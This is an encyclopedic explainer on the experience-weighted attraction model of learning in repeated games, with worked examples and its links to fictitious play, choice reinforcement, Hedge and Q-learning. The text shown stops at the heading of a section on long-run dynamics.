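# Experience-weighted attraction (EWA): a model of how people learn from experience, and its use in reinforcement learning agents

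## Two older accounts of learning, and the question EWA was built to answer

Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) is a mathematical model of how people change their choices when they play the same game many times. The economist Colin Camerer and the management scientist Teck-Hua Ho developed it in the late 1990s, and its standard statement is *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999). The model gives each of a player's possible actions a numerical score, called its attraction. Attractions fade from round to round, but an action the player took gains from the payoff it earned, and an action the player didn't take can gain from the payoff it would have earned. The higher an action's attraction, the more likely the player is to choose it next.

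Before EWA, economists had two main accounts of this kind of learning, and most thought the two had little in common. One experiment illustrates how the accounts differ.

### A game for nine players

In 1991 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which groups of nine people each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking. The number stood for effort. The experimenters announced the median (the fifth of the nine numbers in order), paid everyone by a formula that all the players knew from the start, and ran the game again, usually for ten rounds. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) gives the formula for the main version. A player earned 60 cents, plus 10 cents times the median, minus 5 cents times the square of the distance between their number and the median.

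A player's payoff is the amount they earn in a round. A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game, which here means a number from 1 to 7. When the median is 4, the seven strategies have the following payoffs.

| Number chosen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the median is 4 | $0.55 | $0.80 | $0.95 | $1.00 | $0.95 | $0.80 | $0.55 |

A player who picked 7 in that round received 55 cents but could have had a dollar by picking 4. That dollar is the foregone payoff of 4, the amount that unchosen strategy would have earned in the round. Players don't receive foregone payoffs, but they can calculate them if they know the rules and the median.

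A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player does as well as possible given what the others are doing. This game has seven equilibria in which players do not randomise, one for each number. If all nine players choose 3, nobody can move the median alone, and anyone who switches to another number just earns less for being away from it. Each player earns $1.30 when all choose 7 and 70 cents when all choose 1. But choosing 7 makes sense only for a player who expects enough of the others to do the same, and only about 15 per cent of players chose it in the first round.

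Every group then settled on the median of its first round, which varied from group to group and was usually below 7. All the groups therefore reached an equilibrium, as equilibrium analysis predicts, but the analysis doesn't predict which of the seven equilibria a group will reach, or explain how our player gets from 7 to 4. In *Behavioural Game Theory*, Camerer, Ho and Chong describe the modern view that equilibrium is the limiting outcome of a learning process that theorists leave unspecified. The two older accounts are attempts to specify that process.

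### Choice reinforcement

The simpler account comes from psychology. People and animals tend to repeat choices that have turned out well, which psychologists since Edward Thorndike in 1898 have called the Law of Effect. The economist Alvin Roth and the psychologist Ido Erev turned this into a model of how people play games, known in this literature as choice reinforcement. In their 1995 paper, *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, each player has a numerical propensity to play each strategy. After a round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the strategy just played and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of playing a strategy is its propensity divided by the sum of all the propensities. Because that sum keeps growing, a payoff in round 50 shifts the probabilities less than the same payoff in round 2, so learning is fast at first and then slows, as it does in most studies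 of practice.

Roth and Erev also tried variants. In one, 5 or 10 per cent of each payoff goes to neighbouring strategies, so that a player keeps experimenting close to what has worked. In another, every propensity also shrinks by 0.1 per cent each round to represent forgetting.

Roth and Erev had a good reason for leaving out foregone payoffs. They wanted a model that used only what players could see, and in many games players cannot know these payoffs. In the ultimatum game, one player demands a share of a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, and the first does not learn which smaller demand would have been accepted.

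Roth and Erev tested their simple reinforcement rule on three games in which standard theory predicts that one player will capture nearly all the gains. Real players moved quickly towards that prediction in a market game and a game about paying for a shared good, but not in the ultimatum game. There, proposers in the United States, Slovenia, Japan and Israel all began by most often demanding half. By the tenth round, the most common demand was still half in the first two countries and somewhat more in the other two. The rule reproduced the fast convergence in the first two games and the lack of it in the ultimatum game. When Roth and Erev started the simulations from each country's first-round behaviour, the simulated paths also diverged much as the real ones had. Proposers quickly learn to avoid greedy demands because a refusal leaves them with nothing, while responders learn to accept tiny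 offers very slowly because they lose almost nothing by refusing.

The pattern was not limited to those three games. In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) collected every experiment they could find with at least a hundred rounds and a single equilibrium in which players must randomise. Across the set, a choice reinforcement model with one adjustable parameter predicted play better than the equilibrium did.

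In the nine-player game the rule looks much worse. Suppose the player starts with equal propensities adding up to 10 (the total Roth and Erev used) and counts payoffs in units of ten cents. Each number then has a probability of 14 per cent. The player picks 7, the median is 4, and the payoff is 5.5 units. The propensity for 7 goes from 1.4 to 6.9 out of a new total of 15.5, so the probability of picking 7 again rises to 45 per cent, and the probability of every other number, including 4, falls to 9 per cent. Earning the lowest payoff in the table has made the player three times as likely to repeat the mistake. Over many rounds the larger payoffs at 4 would shift the player toward 4, but slowly. Crawford reports that in these coordination games choice reinforcement produces adjustments about ten times too slow, and that tuning the parameters does not fix this, because it upsets the balance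 between the random and systematic parts of learning.

### Belief learning

In the other account, belief learning, players forecast the others' next choices from their past ones and then pick a strategy that would do well if the forecast came true. *Belief Learning*, a survey of such models, traces the idea to the nineteenth-century economist Cournot, in whose model competing firms each respond to what their rivals did last. The best-known later version is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Its players consider the whole record instead of the last round and treat the frequency of each past choice as the probability of seeing it next. Weighted fictitious play lies between the two, counting recent rounds more than old ones.

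Suppose the announced medians have been 4, 4, 4 and 5. A Cournot player expects another 5 and chooses 5. A fictitious player puts the chance of 4 at three in four and chooses 4. A weighted fictitious player who counts each round half as much as the one after it puts the chance of 5 at 53 per cent and chooses 5.

Crawford fits these rules into a single equation, in which a player's next number is a weighted average of the player's last number and the latest median, plus some random variation. Full weight on the latest median gives Cournot's rule, and a weight that shrinks over the rounds gives fictitious play. He argues for starting here rather than from choice reinforcement because players in these experiments seemed to understand that the goal was to match the median, and a model that includes this understanding describes them better. This argument is hard to dispute for a game whose rules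 are read aloud to everyone, but it is much less clear for the ultimatum game, where a proposer sees only whether the offer was accepted or refused.

Belief learning also has weaknesses. Slembeck (1997), in *A Behavioral Approach to Learning in Economics*, points out that a fictitious player tracks only frequencies, so may never notice a cycle, and ignores how today's choice will affect what others do tomorrow. If the median alternated forever between 1 and 7, a fictitious player with a long memory would keep choosing 4 and miss by three every time.

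There is also evidence that people use more information than past choices. In a later version of the experiment, 18 people bid in each round for the nine places in the game. Without the auction, all six groups had ended at an inefficient equilibrium. With it, all eight groups bid the price up to a level that players could recover only at the best equilibrium, and then reached that equilibrium within three to five rounds. One reading is that players took the price as a sign of what the others intended, an inference that neither account includes.

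### Different in kind, or in degree?

Slembeck describes the contrast as was usual at the time, with fictitious players updating on their opponents' play and reinforcement learners on their own payoffs. It was easy to conclude that these were separate mental processes. *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) quotes the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who held that success and failure act directly on choice probabilities in the simple kind of learning, whereas in belief learning experience changes beliefs and so affects behaviour only indirectly.

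In the nine-player game, however, a player who forms no beliefs and simply credits every strategy with its received or foregone payoff ranks the strategies exactly as a fictitious player does, as long as the player treats the median as given. After medians of 4, 4, 4 and 5, a fictitious player expects the number 4 to pay three-quarters of $1.00 plus a quarter of $1.05, or $1.0125. The average payoff that 4 earned, or would have earned, over those four rounds is also $1.0125. The two figures match for each of the other numbers too.

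If so, the accounts differ largely in how much weight they give foregone payoffs. Choice reinforcement gives them no weight, and belief learning gives them full weight. Real people may fall somewhere in between, and the parameter δ (delta) in EWA measures the weight they give foregone payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From a working paper to *Econometrica*

Camerer and Ho were presenting the idea by July 1996, to the Society for Mathematical Psychology among others. The California Institute of Technology issued it in March 1997 as a working paper, *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Games: A Unifying Approach* (Camerer and Ho, 1997). The article published in *Econometrica* in July 1999 dropped the subtitle and had "normal form games" in its title. These games can be written as a table of payoffs, and each player picks a strategy without seeing what the others pick. The narrower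 title fits the model, since a player in such a game who learns what the others did can usually work out the foregone payoffs.

Camerer and Ho explained their purpose in a companion chapter published the same year, *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Games* (1999). They wrote that theorists had mostly asked which equilibria various learning rules would produce, whereas they wanted to know which learning models best describe human behaviour.

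That question is harder to answer than where a group will settle. In the nine-player game, a theory of end states is tested once per group, on where the group settled. A model of learning in Camerer and Ho's sense has to assign a probability to each of the seven numbers, for each player, before each round, from what that player has done and seen so far. Over ten rounds that comes to 90 choices per group, 81 of them after the players have some experience to learn from. *Learning and Equilibrium in Games* (2008), a later summary of the programme, describes the aim as explaining how every choice in an experiment arose from earlier behaviour and experience, with one model that needs little adjustment from game to game.

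Roth and Erev had argued that the path of play over the first rounds matters more than where a model ends up after a million, and they compared simulated paths with real ones. Camerer and Ho tested the models on individual choices. To guard against overfitting, they estimated the parameters on part of each data set and predicted the rest. Across three sets of experiments, including the nine-player median game, they generally rejected both older models in favour of EWA, though belief learning sometimes did better.

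### Reinforcement learning, inductive bias and the other EWA

Camerer and Ho's abstract describes "reinforcement learning" as a special case of EWA, which can mislead readers from computer science. They mean choice reinforcement. In machine learning, reinforcement learning (RL) is a field concerned with programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. These programs usually have to handle changing situations and delayed rewards. A chess program, for example, must work out which of its forty moves led to the win. In the nine-player game, the payoff comes immediately and is for the number just chosen. RL methods are also judged by how much reward they collect, while choice reinforcement models are judged by how closely they match people's behavior, including that of people who do badly. From here on, "choice reinforcement" means the economists' model and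 "RL" means the machine-learning field.

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that makes it favour some solutions before it has seen much data. The term matters when engineers build ideas like EWA into artificial agents. For example, if three points on a graph lie roughly along a line, a program that can draw only straight lines will predict that a fourth point lies near that line. A program that can draw any curve may pass through all three points exactly and then swing wildly to either side of them. The straight-line program needs far fewer points to predict well if the true relationship is roughly straight, but more data won't correct its errors if the relationship is not.

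The abbreviation is also ambiguous. In online learning theory, the study of algorithms that must decide round by round as data come in, "EWA" often stands for "exponentially weighted average", a method for choosing among several actions or forecasters. After each round, it multiplies each option's weight by a factor that depends exponentially on how well that option did, then chooses or averages the options in proportion to their weights. People use it because it has a guarantee that, whatever happens, its total loss will not greatly exceed that of the best single option in hindsight, not because it describes how people learn. The two rules are different except in one case. A player in Camerer and Ho's model chooses exactly as the exponential method does if the player starts with equal attractions, counts foregone payoffs in full, forgets nothing, adds payoffs up without averaging them, and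 turns attractions into probabilities by the logit rule, which is also exponential.

A third use of the name is EWA-VQ-ODT, an artificial agent that Aref and Mandayam proposed in 2025, with a memory inspired by Camerer and Ho's model. The agent's two main parameters are named φ and δ, as in the original model, but have different meanings.

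## The EWA rule step by step, and the older rules it contains

A player in Camerer and Ho's model carries only two things from one round to the next, an attraction for each action and an experience weight N, which measures how much past experience the attractions reflect. After each round the player updates N, uses it to update the attractions, and turns the attractions into probabilities for the next choice. The three steps below follow Camerer and colleagues, with small changes of notation.

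- Experience weight: N(t) = φ(1 − κ) × N(t−1) + 1
- Attraction of action j: Aⱼ(t) = ( φ × N(t−1) × Aⱼ(t−1) + Dⱼ(t) × πⱼ(t) ) ÷ N(t)
- Probability of choosing j next: Pⱼ(t+1) = exp(λAⱼ(t)) ÷ Σₖ exp(λAₖ(t))

Here t is the round number, and πⱼ(t) is the payoff that action j earned, or would have earned, against what the other players did in round t. The weight Dⱼ(t) is 1 if the player chose j and δ otherwise. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the sum in the last line is over all the player's actions.

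### What the parameters do

Each round, the experience weight N(t) keeps a share φ(1 − κ) of its old value and gains 1. Camerer and Ho's 1999 article calls that share ρ, while later work uses κ, so ρ = φ(1 − κ). With φ = 0.9, κ = 0 and N(0) = 1, the weight goes 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and so on towards 10. Galla and Farmer (2011) give the general limit, 1 ÷ (1 − φ(1 − κ)), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. The attraction equation divides by N(t), so the newest payoff has a weight of 1 ÷ N(t). In this example, that weight is 53 per cent in the first round, 37 per cent in the second and eventually 10 per cent, so learning slows as experience accumulates.

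The parameter φ controls how fast old payoffs lose influence. A payoff from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as one from the latest round when φ = 0.9, and less than a thousandth as much when φ = 0.5. Camerer and colleagues prefer to interpret this decay as players deliberately discarding old information because they know the situation is changing, rather than as forgetting, the more obvious interpretation. Firms similarly scrap equipment sooner when technology changes quickly.

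The effect of κ is easiest to see in a long game. In this example, one action always pays half a unit more than another, the player counts foregone payoffs in full, and φ = 0.9 and λ = 1. With κ = 0, attractions are averages of payoffs, so the gap between the two settles at 0.5 and the player picks the better action 62 per cent of the time. With κ = 1, attractions are running totals, so the gap grows to 5 and the player picks the better action 99 per cent of the time. Camerer and colleagues compare the effect of κ to the distinction in machine learning between exploring an environment and exploiting what one already knows, where a player with a high κ locks in to one action.

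Raising λ would also produce lock-in. λ sets how strongly choices follow attractions. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very large λ the player almost always takes the action with the highest attraction. Once N has settled, κ and λ affect choices in the same way, because κ appears in Galla and Farmer's simplified update for that stage only in the factor 1 − φ(1 − κ), which multiplies each new payoff. With φ = 0.9, a player with κ = 1 and λ = 0.1 ends up choosing just like one with κ = 0 and λ = 1. The two differ only in the early rounds, while N is still growing, so making an experiment longer adds little information about which player produced the data.

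The remaining parameter, δ, is the weight on foregone payoffs. Camerer and colleagues suggest that it reflects imagination, regret, or how reliable a player's information about foregone payoffs is. They also offer a psychological interpretation, in which a fast, automatic process reinforces whatever the player just did and a slower, deliberate process checks whether another choice would have done better. On this view, δ is the strength of the slower process. The equations don't require this interpretation. A player could weight foregone payoffs at one half for other reasons, such as doubting that the others would have behaved the same way if the player had chosen differently.

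The starting values N(0) and Aⱼ(0) are also parameters. They represent what the player brings to the first round. N(0) acts like the strength of a prior belief, so a larger value makes the first few payoffs matter less. Researchers often fix some of these values to simplify the model. Camerer and colleagues set N(0) to 1 because it has little effect on the model's fit, and *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) sets all the starting values by hand, leaving δ, φ and ρ to govern the updating.

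### Two rounds worked in full

A player has two actions, X and Y, and the opponent can play Left or Right. The payoff from X is 2 against Left and 3 against Right. The payoff from Y is 4 against Left and 1 against Right. Let φ = 0.9, κ = 0, λ = 1 and N(0) = 1. Both attractions start at zero, so the player is equally likely to choose either action in the first round.

Suppose the player chooses X and the opponent plays Left. The player receives 2 and would have received 4 from Y. The experience weight becomes 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9. The attraction of X becomes (0 + 2) ÷ 1.9 = 1.05 whatever δ is, because the player chose X. The attraction of Y becomes δ × 4 ÷ 1.9, which is 0 for δ = 0, 1.05 for δ = 0.5 and 2.11 for δ = 1. The logit rule depends only on the difference between the two attractions, and it gives probabilities of repeating X of 0.74, 0.50 and 0.26 respectively, so a player with δ = 0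 is nearly three times as likely to repeat X as a player with δ = 1.

Suppose that in the second round the player chooses Y and the opponent switches to Right. The player receives 1 and would have received 3 from X. The experience weight becomes 0.9 × 1.9 + 1 = 2.71. With δ = 0.5, the attraction of X becomes (0.9 × 1.9 × 1.05 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 2.71 = 1.22, and that of Y becomes (0.9 × 1.9 × 1.05 + 1) ÷ 2.71 = 1.03.

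| δ | X after round 1 | Y after round 1 | Chance of X in round 2 | X after round 2 | Y after round 2 | Chance of X in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 1.77 | 1.70 | 0.52 |

After two rounds, the three players have nearly the same preference for X, but for different reasons. The player with δ = 0 has tried each action once and earned slightly more from X. The player with δ = 1 has effectively seen how both actions do against Left and against Right, and prefers X because Right came more recently.

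### Do unchosen actions fade?

An action can gain attraction in EWA even when the player does not choose it. In the table, the player did not choose X in the second round. Its attraction fell from 1.05 to 0.66 with δ = 0, but rose to 1.22 with δ = 0.5 and to 1.77 with δ = 1. Short descriptions of EWA often give the impression that unchosen actions always lose attraction. For example, *Mental Accounts for Actions* (Aref and Mandayam, 2025) describes the mechanism as "decaying attractions for unchosen/unsuccessful actions" together with reinforcement after successful choices.

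Decay applies to every attraction, including that of the action just chosen. What an unchosen action also gets is δ times its foregone payoff, and whether it gains or loses overall depends on which effect is larger. When κ = 0 there is a simple test, because the attraction equation then rearranges to

Aⱼ(t) = Aⱼ(t−1) + ( Dⱼ(t) × πⱼ(t) − Aⱼ(t−1) ) ÷ N(t).

Each attraction moves part of the way from its old value towards the latest payoff, with foregone payoffs multiplied by δ. An unchosen action therefore gains whenever δ times its foregone payoff exceeds its current attraction. In the second round of the example, X's foregone payoff of 3 is halved to 1.5, which exceeds its attraction of 1.05, so X gains. Unchosen actions simply fade only when δ = 0, and even then their attractions stay the same if φ = 1 and κ = 1, because nothing decays.

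Aref and Mandayam include foregone payoffs when they state the full equation, but their summary fits the agent they went on to build, which leaves those payoffs out, better than it fits Camerer and Ho's model. They also use φ for the share of an attraction that the player loses each round, while Camerer and Ho use it for the share kept, so a φ of 0.9 means almost no memory in Aref and Mandayam's paper and a long memory in Camerer and Ho's. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) makes the opposite simplification, saying that EWA combines the two older accounts "by assigning equal weight to realized and forgone payoffs", which is true only when δ = 1.

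### Where foregone payoffs come from, and where zero is

When δ is above 0, the player needs a figure for what each unchosen action would have earned. If the player can't calculate it, the modeller has to supply a substitute. Camerer and colleagues applied EWA to games where players move in turn, so some branches are never reached and nobody learns what they would have earned there. They tried past results, the average of the lowest and highest possible payoffs, and, in one game, the other player's stated response to the path not taken. They found that these substitutes fitted equally well. In the vaccination model of *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions*, people estimate the foregone payoff from their neighbours' average infection rate.

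The effect of a given δ depends on where zero is on the payoff scale. Camerer and colleagues subtract the smallest possible payoff from every payoff so that none is negative. In the nine-player game, a player who picks 7 when the median is 4 earns 55 cents instead of the dollar that 4 would have paid. With the original payoffs and equal starting attractions, the player becomes more likely to choose 4 than to repeat 7 if δ × 1.00 is greater than 0.55. The lowest payoff in that game is a loss of $1.10, for choosing 7 when the median is 1. After the subtraction, the two payoffs are 1.65 and 2.10, and δ has to exceed about 0.79.

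The adjustment has no such effect when δ = 1, because it then adds the same amount to every attraction and the logit rule depends only on the differences between them. When δ is below 1, chosen actions get the full constant and unchosen ones get only δ times it. Estimates of δ therefore depend partly on where a study places zero on its payoff scale, so comparing them across studies that place it differently is risky.

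### Choice reinforcement, cumulative and averaged

Setting δ = 0 removes foregone payoffs and leaves choice reinforcement, which comes in two kinds. If κ = 1 and N(0) = 1, the experience weight stays at 1 for ever and the attraction equation becomes

Aⱼ(t) = φ × Aⱼ(t−1) + (the payoff, if the player chose j).

This is cumulative choice reinforcement. With φ = 1, each action's attraction is a running total of the payoffs received from it, like the propensities in Roth and Erev's basic model.

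Roth and Erev use a different choice rule, though. They divide each propensity by the total, which makes learning slow down over time. Under the logit rule, adding one unit to an action's attraction multiplies the odds of choosing it by exp(λ) in any round, so a player with cumulative attractions doesn't slow down in this way. Camerer and Ho leave the choice rule open in their general statement of EWA and give logit as an example, so Roth and Erev's model falls within EWA only if their choice rule replaces logit.

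If κ = 0 instead, the result is averaged choice reinforcement, in which each attraction is a weighted average with N(t) as the denominator. The average includes all rounds, counting a payoff of zero for each round in which the player did not choose the action.

EWA does not contain every reinforcement model in psychology. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) notes that EWA with δ = 0 does not reduce to the version of the Bush–Mosteller model that the paper simulates. Bush and Mosteller's model, from the 1950s, changes choice probabilities directly instead of calculating them from a score.

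### Why belief learning is a kind of reinforcement

In the nine-player game, a fictitious player's expected payoffs matched the averages of received and foregone payoffs. A few lines of algebra show why this is also true in other normal form games.

A weighted fictitious player keeps a count for each of the opponent's possible actions. After every round, the player multiplies all the counts by φ and adds 1 to the count of the action the opponent just took. The believed probability of an action is its count divided by the total of all the counts. Since the total also shrinks by φ and then gains 1, it follows

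N(t) = φ × N(t−1) + 1,

which is the EWA experience weight with κ = 0. Write Bₖ(t) for the believed probability that the opponent will play k. The count of k is N(t) × Bₖ(t), so

Bₖ(t) = ( φ × N(t−1) × Bₖ(t−1) + (1 if the opponent played k, otherwise 0) ) ÷ N(t).

The expected payoff of the player's own action j is the sum, over all k, of Bₖ(t) times the payoff of j against k. Multiply both sides of the last equation by that payoff and add up over k. On the left is the expected payoff Eⱼ(t). On the right, the old beliefs turn into the old expected payoff, and the 1s and 0s pick out a single term, the payoff of j against what the opponent actually did. This is πⱼ(t), whether or not the player chose j. So

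Eⱼ(t) = ( φ × N(t−1) × Eⱼ(t−1) + πⱼ(t) ) ÷ N(t),

and that is the attraction equation with δ = 1 and κ = 0. If attractions and expected payoffs start out equal, they stay equal in every later round. Applying the equation repeatedly back to the first round shows what the expected payoff consists of: a weighted average of everything j has earned or would have earned, with each payoff discounted by φ for every round since, plus whatever remains of the starting value.

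The player in the worked example started from attractions of zero, which no belief about the opponent can produce, since X never pays less than 2. But a fictitious player can have the same choice probabilities in every round, even though only the fictitious player forms beliefs about the opponent. This player starts by thinking Left and Right equally likely, with a total count of 1, and so expects 2.5 from both X and Y. After Left in round 1, the count for Left is 1.45 out of 1.9, and the expected payoffs are 2.24 for X and 3.29 for Y. The gap is 1.05, as in the bottom row of the table, so the chance of X is again 0.26. After Right in round 2, the expected payoffs are 2.52 for X and 2.44 for Y, and the chance of X is 0.52.

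Camerer and colleagues conclude that the beliefs are an "epiphenomenon", which drops out when the update is written in terms of expected payoffs. The mathematics is right, but it doesn't follow that people who behave this way have no beliefs. The proof shows that choices alone can't distinguish the two descriptions. Asking players for their forecasts, or recording what information they look up, might distinguish them.

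The equivalence also has limits. Belief learning restricts the starting attractions to values that some belief could produce, while EWA allows any starting values. The proof also treats everything the others do in a round as a single event. Suppose two opponents each play heads or tails, and the player can bet that they will match. After one round of two heads and one of two tails, the bet would have won both times, so its average payoff is the highest possible. A fictitious player who tracks each opponent separately, and assumes that they act independently, believes that each plays heads half the time and expects the bet to win only half the time. EWA with δ = 1 instead matches a fictitious player who tracks combinations of the opponents' moves.

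Changing φ moves the rule between the older belief models. With φ = 1 past experience does not decay, and the result is Brown's fictitious play. With φ = 0 the experience weight is always 1 and each attraction is the payoff that the action earned, or would have earned, in the last round, which is Cournot's rule. In both classical models the player always takes the best action, so EWA matches them exactly only in the limit of very large λ. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, therefore call fictitious play and best-response dynamics, their name for Cournot's rule, limiting cases of EWA.

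### A cube of learning rules

Since δ, φ and κ each run from 0 to 1, Camerer and colleagues draw the EWA family as a cube in which each point is a learning rule. Weighted fictitious play is the edge with δ = 1 and κ = 0, which runs from Cournot at φ = 0 to ordinary fictitious play at φ = 1. Averaged choice reinforcement is the edge with δ = 0 and κ = 0, and cumulative choice reinforcement is the edge with δ = 0 and κ = 1.

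The cube's eight corners give only six different rules. When φ = 0, the player keeps nothing from earlier rounds and N(t) is 1 for any κ, so corners that differ only in κ give the same rule. The table does not account for starting values.

| δ | φ | κ | Attraction of an action | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Its payoff in the last round if chosen, otherwise zero | Choice reinforcement with no memory |
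| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Its payoff in the last round, received or foregone | Cournot |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Total received from it, divided by the number of rounds | Averaged choice reinforcement |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Total received from it | Cumulative choice reinforcement |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Average of its received and foregone payoffs | Fictitious play |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Total of its received and foregone payoffs | Hedge |

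The inside of the cube contains rules that had no name before EWA, and estimates from experiments with people are spread throughout it. Other researchers have since used the cube as a source of learning rules to study. For example, *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) tests whether its findings about noisy players also hold for four other learning rules, all special cases of EWA: stochastic fictitious play, payoff-informed learning and two variants of reinforcement learning.

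### The unfamiliar corner

When δ, φ and κ are all 1, EWA is the exponentially weighted average method of online learning theory, also called Hedge. Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote in 2002 that this corner was unfamiliar, which may have been true for economists, but computer scientists already knew it well. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduce it with the example of a gambler who keeps losing on horses and decides to divide each race's stake among his friends according to how well they have been doing.

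In their version, each option has a loss between 0 and 1 in each round, and the gambler multiplies that option's weight by β to the power of the loss, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

Hedge is EWA with δ, φ, κ and N(0) all set to 1. The experience weight then stays at 1, and the attraction equation reduces to Aⱼ(t) = Aⱼ(t−1) + πⱼ(t). If we define the weight of an action as Wⱼ = exp(λAⱼ), the logit rule makes the probability of an action its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Adding πⱼ(t) to the attraction multiplies the weight by exp(λπⱼ(t)), which is the reward form of Hedge given in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022). Freund and Schapire's version uses losses. If payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is 1 minus the payoff, and β = exp(−λ), then each weight is multiplied by β raised to the loss and by a constant, exp(λ). The constant is the same for every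 action, so it cancels. Their starting weights, which they describe as a kind of prior over the strategies, correspond to EWA's starting attractions.

At this corner, the player from the worked example starts with a weight of 1 on both X and Y. After round 1 the weights are exp(2) = 7.4 for X and exp(4) = 54.6 for Y, so the chance of repeating X is 0.12. In round 2 X's weight grows by a factor of exp(3) and Y's by exp(1). Both weights are then 148, and the player is indifferent again.

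The only difference between Hedge and fictitious play with a logit rule is that Hedge adds up payoffs instead of averaging them. Suppose one action pays 0.1 more on average than the other, and λ = 1. After 100 rounds, the logit fictitious player sees a gap of about 0.1 and picks the better action 52 per cent of the time. The Hedge player sees a gap of 10 and picks it more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, call the general method a soft version of fictitious play and say that several fields discovered it independently. *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging* (2016) uses terms even closer to EWA's, describing Hedge players as keeping a "performance score" for each action, built from cumulative payoffs.

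Freund and Schapire showed that if the gambler sets β suitably, the total loss exceeds that of the best single option by at most √(2T ln n) + ln n, where T is the number of rounds and n the number of options. This holds even if an adversary who knows the gambler's current weights chooses the losses. With seven options, the excess loss is at most about 22 out of a possible 100 over 100 rounds, and at most about 199, or 2 per cent, over 10,000 rounds. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the best β in their formula corresponds to a λ of about 0.18 in the shorter game and 0.02 in the longer one. The guarantee therefore applies to a Hedge player whose λ suits the length of the game. A researcher who fits EWA to people's choices uses whatever λ describes those people best, and has no reason to expect that value to provide the guarantee.

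Like belief learning, Hedge uses the loss of every action in every round, including the actions the player did not choose. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), which studies language models in route-choice games, sets out the algorithm step by step and contrasts it with a relative called EXP3, which has only the loss of the chosen action. EXP3 divides that loss by the probability of having chosen the action, so that rarely tried actions count for more when the player does try them. EWA has no such correction, so EXP3 is not a case of EWA with δ = 0.

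When δ and κ are still 1 but φ is below 1, EWA becomes Hedge with a fading memory, the rule Galla and Farmer chose for their study of complicated games. They say it kept the mathematics tractable while staying reasonably close to how people play.

### Q-learning, just outside the cube

Stateless Q-learning, a familiar rule from RL, is not among the older rules that EWA contains. It is the simplest way in RL to learn which action is best. The agent keeps an estimated value for each action and, after trying one, moves that action's estimate part of the way towards the reward received. If Q is the old estimate, r the reward and α the learning rate, the new estimate is Q + α(r − Q). The rule is "stateless" because it ignores any differences between situations. Psychologists know the same update as the Rescorla–Wagner rule. With a softmax (logit) choice rule, it looks very much like averaged choice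 reinforcement.

Q-learning and averaged choice reinforcement update the chosen action in the same way. With δ = 0 and κ = 0, the rearranged attraction equation moves the chosen action's attraction towards the payoff by a fraction 1 ÷ N(t), which is the learning rate. Q-learning leaves the estimates of unchosen actions unchanged, while averaged choice reinforcement moves them towards zero by the same fraction.

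*A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) explains the Rescorla–Wagner rule with a traveller who chooses every day between two routes, A and B, and expects each to take 25 minutes. If the traveller tries B and it takes 40 minutes, a learning rate of 0.9 raises the expectation for B to 38.5 minutes, while a rate of 0.1 raises it to 26.5. The expectation for A stays at 25 because the traveller has learned nothing about it.

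Under averaged choice reinforcement, the result for A depends on how payoffs are measured. If they are minutes lost, A moves one tenth of the way to zero, from −25 to −22.5, so route A now seems faster because nobody drove it. If they are minutes saved compared with an hour's journey, A moves from 35 to 31.5 and seems slower. Subtracting the smallest payoff, as Camerer and colleagues do, always gives the second result, so not choosing an action makes it look worse. Q-learning avoids this problem because it leaves the values of unchosen actions unchanged.

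The difference persists however long the game lasts. Suppose one action always pays 10 and another pays 2, and the player chooses the first in one round out of ten and the second in the other nine. Q-learning's values approach 10 and 2. The attractions in averaged choice reinforcement hover around 1 and 1.8, because they mix how good an action is with how often the player has used it. This is a serious defect in a method for finding the best action, but it might be an advantage in a description of habit, if people really do drift away from good options they rarely use.

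No setting of δ, φ and κ turns EWA into Q-learning. Q-learning leaves the values of unchosen actions unchanged. For EWA to do the same round after round, δ must be 0 and φ × N(t−1) must equal N(t), which requires φ = 1 and a constant N. The chosen action's attraction then adds up payoffs, whereas Q-learning moves the chosen action's value towards them. EWA includes cumulative and averaged choice reinforcement, so it always fits the data used for estimation at least as well as either. This guarantee does not extend to Q-learning, which is the "reinforcement learning" that *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* fits alongside EWA.

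## What mathematics and simulation say about EWA players over many rounds

If every player in a game follows the EWA rule for a very long time, their choices may never stop changing, and if they do stop, the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. Theorists have studied this with proofs and simulations, nearly always using simplified versions of the rule.

### Settling for less than the best reply

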